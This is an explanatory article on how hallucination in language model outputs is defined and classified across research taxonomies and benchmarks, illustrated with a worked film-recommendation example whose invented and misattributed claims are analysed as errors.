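# Types of hallucination in language model outputs and their relation to conversational context

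## What a chat model is given and how its reply can go wrong

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact without support from anything it could properly rely on. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce more text, and chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The best-known hallucinations are inventions, such as a court ruling that no court issued. A less well-known kind concerns the conversation itself. For example, a user mentions a nut allergy, and two messages later the model offers a recipe with "the almonds you asked for". A reader needs a legal database to find out that the ruling does not exist, but can catch the almond error by rereading the conversation.

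Both errors can occur in one reply, even in one sentence, and telling them apart requires some idea of what information the model had when it wrote the reply.

### One long text with labels

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each possible next token is. The system adds one of the likely tokens to the end and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) also describe language models as predicting the next token from the previous ones in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of hallucination research. This process doesn't change tokens already written, though the model can write a correction later.

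A chat model receives the conversation as a single text, even though it appears on screen as separate messages. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library of open models, describes the conversion. Software joins the messages, each labelled with its speaker, into one sequence and adds special marker tokens to show where each turn begins (a turn is one message by the user or the model). The markers vary between models, even those built on the same base model. Without the marker that opens its own turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

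A chat usually has more speakers than the two shown on the screen. OpenAI (2025) lists five in its description of the format for its gpt-oss models: system, developer, user, assistant (the model) and tool (a program the model can call, such as a search engine). When instructions conflict, those from speakers earlier in that list take precedence. Most users never see the system and developer messages, so the context, meaning everything the model receives when it writes a reply, is generally larger than the conversation the user sees.

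The model also does not carry the conversation over from one turn to the next. By default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the programmer sends the whole history with every request, although a feature now in beta lets Anthropic's servers store it. That history includes the model's earlier replies, and it can also include replies the programmer wrote and labeled as the model's. An old reply is therefore more text for the model to continue from, under a different label.

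The context has a maximum size, called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives it as one million tokens for the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 200,000 for some older ones. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software around the model may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, so the model no longer has their exact wording. Anthropic warns that even within the window, accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows.

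Attention is the operation that links a new token to the earlier ones. It weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current position and draws in information from those with the most weight. If the model is about to name the user's sister, attention makes the name available from a message several paragraphs back.

### Two places to get a fact from

A chat model draws on two sources, the context and what it learned in training. The latter is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge. It can be incomplete, outdated or inconsistent. It can also conflict with the context, and Augenstein cites studies in which models often ignored the context when that happened.

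A model can use parametric knowledge to answer who directed a famous film, but it can learn the name of the user's sister only from the context. Most replies draw on both sources, and the mixture is hard to measure. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), a study of how well models use the text they receive, splits replies into small units, credits to the context whatever the input entails, and counts everything else as parametric knowledge. This is a reasonable way to estimate roughly how much a model relies on its input, but it is too coarse for studying errors because it counts both inventions and garbled versions of what the user said as parametric knowledge.

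### The word and its rival

According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the term "hallucination" came to language research from computer vision, where it at first referred to useful techniques such as sharpening a low-resolution image by filling in plausible detail. The survey defines hallucination in language as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which was for years the standard definition. In a dialogue, the source is the conversation so far and any background text the system supplies. The survey also distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

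Later authors extended the word "hallucination" to false statements about the world made without any source text, and they no longer agreed on its meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from openly expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Two papers that report a "hallucination rate" may therefore have counted different things.

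The reply "I'm not sure" presents nothing as fact, so it is not a hallucination. Adding a true fact that the user never mentioned is not hallucination either, provided the model's training gave it good grounds for the claim.

Some authors prefer the term "confabulation". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. They argue that the model makes things up, which is closer to what some patients with dementia or brain injury do when they supply false details without recognising them as false. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) also favour the term in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, but they base the comparison on outward behaviour, not mechanism. The American standards agency NIST uses "confabulation" in its *Artificial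 Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for false content, output that diverges from the prompt, and output that contradicts earlier statements in the same context.

The psychiatric objection to "hallucination" is fair, but the proposed replacement, "confabulation", has also already come to mean different things. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model gives the right protein variant on one run and a neighbouring one on the next. Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that persist however the question is phrased, which is close to the opposite. NIST records a complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to machines, but a term borrowed from patients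 with failing memories is open to much the same complaint. People do at least recognise the word "hallucination".

### Ana and the film

Suppose a user writes, "I love horror, but my sister Ana can't stand it. We both liked *Arrival*. What can we watch together?" The model replies that since Ana loves horror and the user wants something under two hours, they should watch *The Quiet Orbit*, by Denis Villeneuve, who directed *Arrival*.

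The reply is fluent and on topic, and anyone skimming it might look for the film. It contains four claims: that Ana loves horror, that the user wants something under two hours, that Villeneuve made a film called *The Quiet Orbit*, and that Villeneuve directed *Arrival*.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, judge such a reply by splitting it into single claims. They argue that judging any claim requires first specifying a reference world, which determines what is true for the purpose at hand; a view, which is the part of that world the model could see; and a conflict policy, which is a rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. In their notation, given an input *x*, a reference world *W* and a policy *P*, a truth function *T* marks each claim *c* as true, false or unknown. The reply contains a hallucination if *T* marks at least one claim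 false.

In their opening example, a model receives a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that an error because it contradicts the passage, but one who works on general knowledge questions would not.

The user's message contradicts the reply's claim about their sister Ana. The user is the one who loves horror, but the reply attributes this to Ana. (Researchers use the term binding for keeping each property with the right person.) The reply would be wrong even if the real Ana secretly enjoyed horror, because the model has only the message to go on. Zhang and colleagues give a more obvious example, in which a model summarising a few lines about a friend named Hill calls the friend Lucas. The name Lucas doesn't appear in the text,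 whereas the reply about Ana uses details from the message but combines them incorrectly.

The two-hour limit is harder to check because no sentence in the message contradicts it. To reject it, a checker has to search the entire context, including any system and developer messages that the user may never have seen, and find no such limit. (This example assumes there are no such messages.) *Arrival* runs 116 minutes, but its length is irrelevant because the claim is about what the user asked for. The verdict also depends on the choice of reference world. If the reference is the user's private wishes, the claim should be marked "unknown", since many people would like a short film. If it is the record of what the user requested, the claim should be marked "false". The second reading is the natural one because the reply gives the limit as a reason for its choice, as though the user had set it.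 The claim is therefore invented content, a detail with no basis anywhere, and also a misstatement of context, because it adds a request to what the user said. A scheme that allows only one label per error would record only one of these problems.

*The Quiet Orbit* does not exist, but the conversation can't show this because the user neither mentioned the film nor ruled it out. Checking requires a catalogue of films, and a fairly recent one, because Villeneuve is still working. Liu and colleagues accept that for open questions of this sort, the reference world has to be a bounded source with a date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia.

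Villeneuve did direct *Arrival*, as the film's credits confirm, but the user never said so. Ji and colleagues point out that material absent from the source can be correct and even helpful, though on a strict source-only reading it still counts as a hallucination. Here the model's parametric knowledge supports the remark, and the request did not forbid outside facts. If a cinema's developer had instructed the model to state only what is in the cinema's programme, the same remark could have been a fault. Even without such an instruction, it does some harm, because a reader who remembers who directed *Arrival* can confirm that part of the sentence and may then trust the rest.

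| Claim in the reply | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana loves horror | The user's sentence about Ana | Contradicted: misstatement of context |
| The user wants something under two hours | The whole context, searched for any such request | Absent: invented content and misstatement of context |
| Villeneuve made *The Quiet Orbit* | A current catalogue of films | No such film: invented content |
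| Villeneuve directed *Arrival* | The credits of *Arrival* | True, though the conversation does not contain it |

A checker with only a film database would catch the invented film, *The Quiet Orbit*, but miss the error about Ana. A checker with only the transcript would catch the errors about Ana and the two hours, but could not tell the invented film from the correct credit, since neither appears in the conversation.

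A strong model in late 2026 would probably not often give a reply this bad after so short a message. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small artificial worlds, where software could compute the right answer to every question. In its grids of rooms and objects, GPT-5.5 went wrong on 0.4% of questions about facts directly in view, 5.9% of those that required tracking things across several earlier observations, and 25.3% of those about what an action would cause. The first two rates are not always so far apart; for Claude Opus 4.6 they were 3.7% and 3.8%. These tasks differ from a chat about films, and both models have since had successors, but the figures suggest that confusions like the one about Ana are more likely when the relevant remark lies many turns back, or when later remarks have changed it. The example puts them in one exchange so that they are easy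 to see.

If the model had instead correctly repeated that Ana can't stand horror and then proposed *The Shining*, the recommendation would be useless but would contain no false statement. Liu and colleagues classify such cases as errors of planning or of following instructions, not as hallucinations.

If the user writes back without correcting anything, the software sends the faulty reply to the model along with the new message. The context now holds two statements about Ana, one from her sibling and one from the model, and a later remark that Ana loves horror would agree with part of that context. Checking a reply "against the context" then has to mean checking it against what the user said and giving the model's earlier words less weight. The OpenAI format ranks the user above the assistant, but that ranking is for conflicts between instructions, not between statements about Ana's taste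 in films.

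## How the errors are classified

Most schemes for classifying hallucinations compare the reply with a document, the user's message, the model's own earlier words or the known facts. They differ over which comparison matters, and several use the same word for different comparisons. The oldest scheme still in use comes from a study of news summaries published two years before ChatGPT was released.

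### Intrinsic and extrinsic

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries of each, four written by computer programs and one by a BBC journalist. A summary contained a hallucination if any part of it lacked support in the article. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count as hallucinations.

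The team classified hallucinations as intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that a reader cannot infer from the document. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One program described Khan as a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error because Khan and the office both appear in the article. Another program wrote of "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

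A third program dated the election to 2016. The date is correct, but the article doesn't give it, so Maynez and colleagues counted it as an extrinsic hallucination, of a kind they called factual. They accepted factual additions that improved the summary, and the BBC's journalists often made them too. The programs were much less reliable than the journalists, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong. That figure is for software from 2020, but with an error rate that high, it made sense to distrust anything that wasn't in the source.

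Ji and colleagues kept both terms in their 2022 survey but changed their meaning. An intrinsic hallucination now contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. The change is small, but it reclassifies some errors. For example, "former London mayor" becomes extrinsic because the Goldsmith article doesn't show whether Khan had ever been mayor.

Ji and colleagues also applied the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors to dialogue. In one example, a hotel-booking system has a record that lists the Pickwick Hotel as moderately priced. If the system tells the customer that the hotel is in a high price range, the error is intrinsic. If it adds that the hotel is in San Diego, which the record doesn't mention, the error is extrinsic. In another example, a chatbot is given a sentence naming the tennis players Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and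 replies that it likes "Roger Nadal" the most. This error is also intrinsic, and is a failure of binding because it joins one player's first name to the other's surname. For question answering, Ji and colleagues found that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes a simple factual mistake intrinsic.

The meaning of "intrinsic" has since broadened again. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) apply it to anything the source sentence does not entail, including additions. Given "it is cold and wet", both "it is not cold and wet" and "it is cold and windy" are intrinsic hallucinations. "It is cold" is acceptable because it omits a detail but adds nothing. They use "extrinsic" for errors that a checker can detect only with outside knowledge.

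### Factuality and faithfulness

The earlier two categories suited single tasks such as summarising. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a scheme for general-purpose chat models, whose errors they saw as mostly factual. The scheme separates errors about the real world from inconsistencies with the user's input or within the reply itself.

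A factuality hallucination is a claim that fails a check against real-world facts, and it comes in two types. Factual contradiction covers claims that conflict with known facts, either through a wrong entity (crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone) or a wrong relation (saying that Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved earlier designs). Factual fabrication covers claims that nobody can verify, such as a reply that blames the construction of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. This type also includes overclaims, such as the claim that the tower is widely recognised as the start of a global green architecture movement.

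A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or from the rest of the reply. Huang and colleagues list three types:

- Instruction inconsistency: the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that it is Paris.
- Context inconsistency: a supplied passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary puts it in the region's mountain ranges.
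- Logical inconsistency: the model correctly reduces an equation to 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3.

The survey also restates "extrinsic" as describing output that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify. Under this definition, the 2016 election date is not extrinsic, because any record of London elections confirms it.

### Input, context and fact

Zhang and colleagues, whose survey also first circulated in 2023, use three categories. Input-conflicting hallucinations deviate from the instructions or material the user provided. Context-conflicting hallucinations conflict with the model's own earlier output. Fact-conflicting hallucinations are inconsistent with established world knowledge or cannot be verified by it.

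"Context" here means only the model's own output. In the paper's example, a user asks about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, without giving a name. The model begins with Adam Silver and a few sentences later is discussing Stern, the previous commissioner.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a project to train hallucination detectors, defines 11 categories of its own and matches them to earlier terms. It pairs Zhang's context-conflicting type with Huang's logical inconsistency, and Zhang's input-conflicting type with Huang's context inconsistency. The "context" errors reported in one paper can therefore be entirely different from those reported in another.

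The match is only approximate because Zhang's input category includes instructions, which Huang's scheme separates out. It is also unclear how to classify an error about something the user said ten turns ago. The user's statement is input by definition, but Zhang and colleagues attribute context-conflicting errors to models losing track of the conversation. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) applied Zhang's scheme to real conversations, with a language model as the judge. The judge's instructions describe input-conflicting errors as failures to answer the question and context-conflicting errors as self-contradictions, so a reply that answers the question but misquotes the user fits neither description.

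### Measuring against the training data

Other work keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but judges extrinsic hallucination against a different source. Weng (2024), in *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, wrote that avoiding it means grounding output in the model's training data. Searching all that data for every reply would take too many resources, so Weng proposed using world knowledge as a proxy.

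Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on the 2022 survey, turned this into a full definition in *HalluLens*. They define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is "not consistent with the training data" and that the input can neither support nor refute. They define an intrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input context, because the input either contradicts it or does not support it. Neither definition requires the output to be false.

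In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the location of the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that answer is out of date, since Paris has hosted the Games, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, the user supplies a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. The model's answer, Paris, is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

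### The reply about Ana, classified six ways

The table shows how each scheme classifies the four claims in the film recommendation from the previous section, assuming that the user's message is the source and that there are no hidden instructions.

| Scheme | Ana loves horror | The user wants under two hours | Villeneuve made *The Quiet Orbit* | Villeneuve directed *Arrival* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
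| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic, but factual |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic, but true |
| Huang and colleagues | Context inconsistency | Context inconsistency or factual fabrication | Factual fabrication | No error |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input-conflicting | Input-conflicting or fact-conflicting | Fact-conflicting | No error |
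| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Extrinsic | No error |
| Xu and colleagues | Contradiction with input content | No clear category | Fabricated entity | No error |

On Ana's taste the schemes differ only in vocabulary. All six register a conflict with what the user wrote.

The *Arrival* credit is true, but the schemes classify it differently. It is an extrinsic hallucination under the two older schemes, Maynez and Ji, because they require support from the source, and the message doesn't name a director. The later schemes accept support from either the world or the training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. Under the definition used by Gogoulou and colleagues, it would be an intrinsic hallucination if a model included it in a paraphrase of the user's message, because the message does not entail it.

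Three schemes classify the model's claim about *The Quiet Orbit* as extrinsic, but for different reasons. Under Ji's definition, it is extrinsic because the user's message neither mentions the film nor rules it out. Under the HalluLens definition, it is extrinsic because the training data presumably contain no such film. HalluLens does not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. If the training data included a fan site's false rumour about a film of that title, the claim would therefore not count as a hallucination.

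The two-hour limit is the hardest error to classify. It fits Ji's wording for "extrinsic" errors, since the message neither supports nor contradicts a time limit. But Ji's explanation of the category is that nobody can assert the addition is wrong, as with the Pickwick Hotel, which may well be in San Diego even though the source doesn't give its location. This explanation doesn't apply to the time limit, which is a claim about the conversation itself and is false because the conversation contains no such limit.

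It is also hard to classify under the other schemes, for different reasons. Huang and colleagues' example of context inconsistency is a contradiction, and their fabrications are about the outside world, so an invented request could go in either category. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. It named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention, and they called this input-conflicting. The time limit looks similar, but they also classify all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting. The HalluLens definitions overlap here, since lack of support from the input can count towards either type.

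HAD, the most detailed of the six schemes, has no obvious category for the error a recommender makes when it invents a preference and attributes it to the user. Its "baseless information" category covers unsupported additions, but only when the task forbids new material, and a request for a film recommendation calls for new material. "Contradiction with input content" requires something in the input that refutes the claim. "Fictional attribution" covers made-up claims about real people or things, but HAD groups it with errors about the world.

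### Whether a factual error is a hallucination

Bang and colleagues object to the schemes of Huang and Zhang because both mix hallucination with factual error. They argue that judging truth requires an outside authority, and people can disagree about which one to trust. A developer can in principle check consistency with the input and the training data without such an authority. Hallucination and factual error also have different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain reduces hallucination but gives it no new knowledge, while a search tool can correct an outdated answer that Bang and colleagues would not count as a hallucination.

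*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its literature review a philosophical objection to the word "hallucination", which is that a model produces text without regard to truth and does not misperceive anything. If so, whether a sentence is true is a poor guide to how the model produced it. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, goes further and classifies even a correct statement, such as a lucky guess, as a factual hallucination when no training example supports it.

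The test is hard to apply because outsiders rarely get to see what a leading model trained on. Bang and colleagues build most of their questions from Wikipedia, assuming the training data include it, and add a test that uses things that do not exist. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, broadly share their definition but point out that a model may have learned something from another source, so a mismatch with a Wikipedia article doesn't prove a mismatch with the training data.

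Under this separation, common misconceptions that a model learns from its training data also don't count as hallucinations. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that credits Edison with inventing the light bulb because its training data repeat the claim. They classify this as a hallucination and HalluLens does not, though the user is misinformed either way. The separation is useful to a developer choosing between giving a model more knowledge and making it more cautious. Someone checking replies from outside will usually consult the same reference sources whichever definition they prefer.

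What does go wrong in practice is that researchers leave the criterion unstated. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied tests that compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. They write *R* ⊨ *c* when the reference *R* gives enough evidence for a claim *c*, *R* ⊭ *c* when it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* when it contradicts the claim. Two different rules can then label an answer *a* as a hallucination:

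- *y*<sub>faith</sub>(*a*, *R*) = 1 if some claim *c* in *a* has *R* ⊭ *c*.
- *y*<sub>fact</sub>(*a*, *R*) = 1 if some claim *c* in *a* has *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or is a specific factual claim that is untrue.

Both rules give 0 to a correct answer with no added detail. They give 1 to a wrong answer or to a correct answer with a false detail. The rules differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. For example, if the reference answer to "Who directed *Arrival*?" is just "Denis Villeneuve", a model that adds the film's correct release year has hallucinated under *y*<sub>faith</sub> but not under *y*<sub>fact</sub>.

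They tested the difference on 300 questions, each answered by three small open models. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them independently. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The automatic labels agreed much less with the human ones. When the researchers reworded a model judge's instructions to ask about factual correctness instead of faithfulness, agreement rose for most combinations of judge and answering model, and false alarms made up a smaller share of the errors.

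Several well-known detection methods have taken their "correct" labels from even cruder comparisons. Valjakka and colleagues list one study that accepts an answer when its word-overlap score with the reference is above 0.3, and another that requires 0.5. Under either threshold, an answer gets no credit for correct information that is missing from the reference. However, Valjakka and colleagues regard *y*<sub>faith</sub> as often the right target for summaries and for answers drawn from retrieved documents.

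### Whether misreading the context is one

Fan and colleagues distinguish in-context hallucination, where a reply lacks grounding in the text provided, from in-parameter hallucination, where it is inconsistent with what the model learned in training. They argue that tests for in-context hallucination are closely tied to instruction following. The prompt tells the model to keep to the given text, so a bad score may reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than a tendency to hallucinate.

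This is convincing for the Olympics on Mars example. The model that answered Paris probably had no difficulty reading the document. It failed to act on the words "according to the doc", without which Paris would have been the right answer. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that when a source contradicts a well-known fact, developers have to decide whether obedience or accuracy matters more for the application. The same doubt applies to any addition to a source, because an addition is an error only if someone asked for none.

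The argument doesn't work for the claim that Ana loves horror. No instruction told the model to stay within the message, but the claim would be wrong under any instruction except a request to make things up, because it is a false statement about a text the model had been given. The two-hour limit is an addition, but it is similar because it is also a statement about the conversation.

HalluHard itself counts misstatements of a source as hallucinations. The benchmark requires models to cite a source for each factual claim, then checks that the source exists and that it contains what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrote that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues mark this as a hallucination, and it would also be a misreading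 of context if the model had just fetched the paper with a search tool. Their doubt therefore fits tests that penalise outside knowledge better than it fits misstatements of a text.

Some failures to follow instructions are not hallucinations. In Huang's example, a model asked to translate a question answers it instead, but its answer, "Paris", is true. Liu and colleagues' unified definition excludes such failures, which seems right.

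### What the 2026 benchmarks count

Huang's types are the most visible in recent test sets. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines how well decision models detect five of them. A decision model is a cheap, fast judge that picks from fixed labels and attaches a probability to each, without writing text. The study assembled 9,852 items from six existing datasets and used a separate yes-or-no test for each type, because one response can contain several. It compared the decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

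The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty responses a judge catches and the share of sound responses it passes. Guessing would score 50% on average.

| Type | What counts | GPT-6 Sol | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | A claim contradicts verifiable facts through a wrong entity or relation | 82% | 79% |
| Factual fabrication | A claim is invented, unverifiable or overstated | 82% | 83% |
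| Context inconsistency | A claim conflicts with the supplied context or lacks support in it | 83% | 83% |
| Logical inconsistency | Claims or reasoning steps in one response contradict each other | 77% | 73% |
| Instruction inconsistency | The response breaks an explicit instruction | 79% | 71% |

The definition of "context inconsistency" has broadened since 2023 and now explicitly includes unsupported additions. The best decision model and GPT-6 Sol tied on this type but made different errors. The decision model missed 31.5% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Another decision model, jev, scored 83% on context and 62% on instructions, which may mean that detecting the two types takes different skills. However, the tests for the two types came from different datasets, which may explain part of the gap.

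All six judges detected fabrications more often than contradictions in HAD's test set, by 12 to 18 percentage points, but showed no consistent gap in a second dataset. GPT-4o inserted the errors in HAD's responses on request, whereas the second dataset contains errors that models made without being asked to. Fabrications may be easier to detect when they are inserted deliberately.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers from a single model, uses much the same terms. Its annotators marked faulty stretches of text rather than whole answers, so an answer can have one label for a wrong name and another for a made-up source. Of the marked stretches, 58.9% were factual contradictions, 27.4% context inconsistencies and 11.1% fabrications.

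The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are also still in use, and their meanings still vary. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, adopt the HalluLens definitions and again use Wikipedia in place of the training data. They tested whether 46 measures of a model's uncertainty could reveal its hallucinations, and found that the link was often weak and varied with the type of hallucination and the model. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines an intrinsic hallucination as an error of interpretation or reasoning between the prompt, the source and the response, and an extrinsic one as an unsupported addition to the source. These definitions are close to those from 2020.

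Kim and colleagues sort errors by how they behave rather than by what they conflict with. They ask the model each question again with different wording and settings. If any version yields the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If every version yields a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. About ten rephrasings are enough for fairly stable labels, though a confabulation is relabeled an illusion if a later rephrasing yields the right answer. Existing remedies helped far more with illusions than with confabulations. The test needs a question with a known answer, and it could show whether a model never registered Ana's taste or failed to use it because of how the question was worded.

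Research on dialogue is still extending the term "hallucination" to more kinds of error. *DialFork* (2026) applies it to errors of procedure in task-based conversations, such as those to book a viewing of a flat. A system commits a procedural hallucination if it repeats a step, skips one, takes steps in the wrong order or pursues a goal the user didn't set. The label is hard to defend because a system can make these errors without stating anything false, although one that asks for a name it already has is plainly losing track of the conversation.

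Because usage is so unsettled, *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detection methods across many benchmarks, treats hallucination as a property of the whole test set-up: the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit a judge examines. On this view, a detector's score holds only for that combination. *Decision Models as Judges* takes its evidence for context inconsistency from a single dataset, RAGTruth, which covers question answering from retrieved passages, summaries, and descriptions of structured data. A score of 83% on RAGTruth is weak evidence that the same judge would notice if a response swapped what a user likes with what the user's sister likes.

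## A finer classification tested on conversations about films

Conversations about films mention many names, and readers can check most claims about who directed or starred in a film against a database. Two research groups used such conversations to classify a model's errors one name at a time. Both worked with OpenDialKG, a 2019 collection of written conversations about films, books, music and sport. Paid participants wrote the conversations in pairs. The first writer opened with a topic, such as a film, and the second replied using facts from Freebase, a public database. As the conversation continued, the second writer saw new facts but could ignore them and just chat.

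### Checking a name against a graph

The facts form a knowledge graph, a network whose points are people, works and other things and whose links are the relations between them. Each link and the two points it joins make a triple of subject, relation and object, such as ⟨*The Dark Knight*, directed by, Christopher Nolan⟩. The OpenDialKG graph has about 1.2 million triples, 101,000 names and 1,357 kinds of relation.

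*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) uses the graph to test for hallucination. The *k*-hop subgraph, written *G*<sub>c</sub><sup>k</sup>, contains everything within *k* links of *c*, the thing under discussion. A factual sentence is a hallucination if no valid path in this subgraph supports it.

Whether a true reply passes the test can depend on *k*. One link leads from *The Dark Knight* to Nolan, and a second leads from Nolan to *Inception*. A reply that correctly mentions *Inception* as another Nolan film therefore passes at *k* = 2 but fails at *k* = 1.

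The paper adapts the two types that Maynez and colleagues defined for news summaries, using the graph as the source instead of the article. An extrinsic hallucination adds text that matches no valid triple in the subgraph. In a conversation about Roald Dahl's *The Witches*, for example, the model generated the claim that Dahl also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells. An intrinsic hallucination uses names from the subgraph but relates them in a way that no direct path supports, as in "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo", which swaps a novelist and a novel.

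To see how common each type was, the team fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on the conversations. Its input included the conversation so far and the relevant triples. The team collected 300 replies under each of five decoding settings, which are rules for picking the next token from the model's probabilities. Three people judged each reply, and their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. About 21% of replies contained a hallucination when the system always picked the most likely token, compared with 40% when it sampled from the 20 most likely.

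The judges could also mark a reply as containing both types. The published percentages correspond to 339 replies with only extrinsic errors, 65 with only intrinsic errors and 52 with both. So 44% of the replies with an intrinsic error also had an extrinsic one, compared with 25% of those without one. The two types occurred together more often than chance would predict under every setting, though each setting had only 5 to 15 replies with both. This doesn't show that one error led to the other, since a longer reply with more names has more room for both.

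Neural Path Hunter repairs a reply by blanking out suspect names and filling the gaps with names from the subgraph. Among 200 GPT-2 replies that the tool had flagged, human judges found hallucinations in 97.5% before the repair and 56.5% after it. Some repairs replaced one type of error with the other. When a user asked whether the footballer Wayne Rooney was married to Coleen Rooney, the model named the tennis player Caroline Wozniacki, and the tool changed the answer to say that Rooney "is married to United Kingdom". The graph does link Rooney to the United Kingdom, but by nationality.

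### Eight ways to get a director wrong

Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, divide the two types into eight categories. In their example, a user asks for films like *The Dark Knight*, is told that it is the sequel to *Batman Begins*, and then asks who directed it and what else that director has made outside the Batman series. The correct reply names Christopher Nolan, *Insomnia* and *Inception*. They illustrate each category by replacing Nolan's name with a wrong one.

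| Category | "The director was..." | Relation to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Steven Spielberg | Not in the subgraph, but similar |
| Extrinsic-hard | Joe Biden | Not in the subgraph; also a person, but otherwise unlike |
| Extrinsic-grouped | Warner Bros. | Not in the subgraph; a related kind of thing, here a company |
| Intrinsic-soft | *The Dark Knight Rises* | In the subgraph and closely related |
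| Intrinsic-hard | United States of America | In the subgraph (Nolan is a citizen) but barely related |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | *Batman Begins* | In the subgraph and already mentioned in the conversation |
| History-corrupted extrinsic | Warner Bros. | Any extrinsic error that follows wrong names earlier on |
| History-corrupted intrinsic | *The Dark Knight* | Any intrinsic error that follows wrong names earlier on |

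For the last two categories, the example changes an earlier turn so that *Spider-Man* becomes the sequel to *The Dark Knight Rises*.

Intrinsic-repetitive hallucination is the category that most resembles losing track of a conversation. *Batman Begins* is a real, relevant film that had already come up, but the reply gives it the wrong role, which is a failure of binding. The researchers' annotation form has a less absurd case, in which a user asks about the cricketer Gautam Gambhir. The reply expresses ignorance of Gambhir and a preference for tennis, then names Gambhir as a favourite player. The supplied facts included a path to Venus Williams, who would have fitted.

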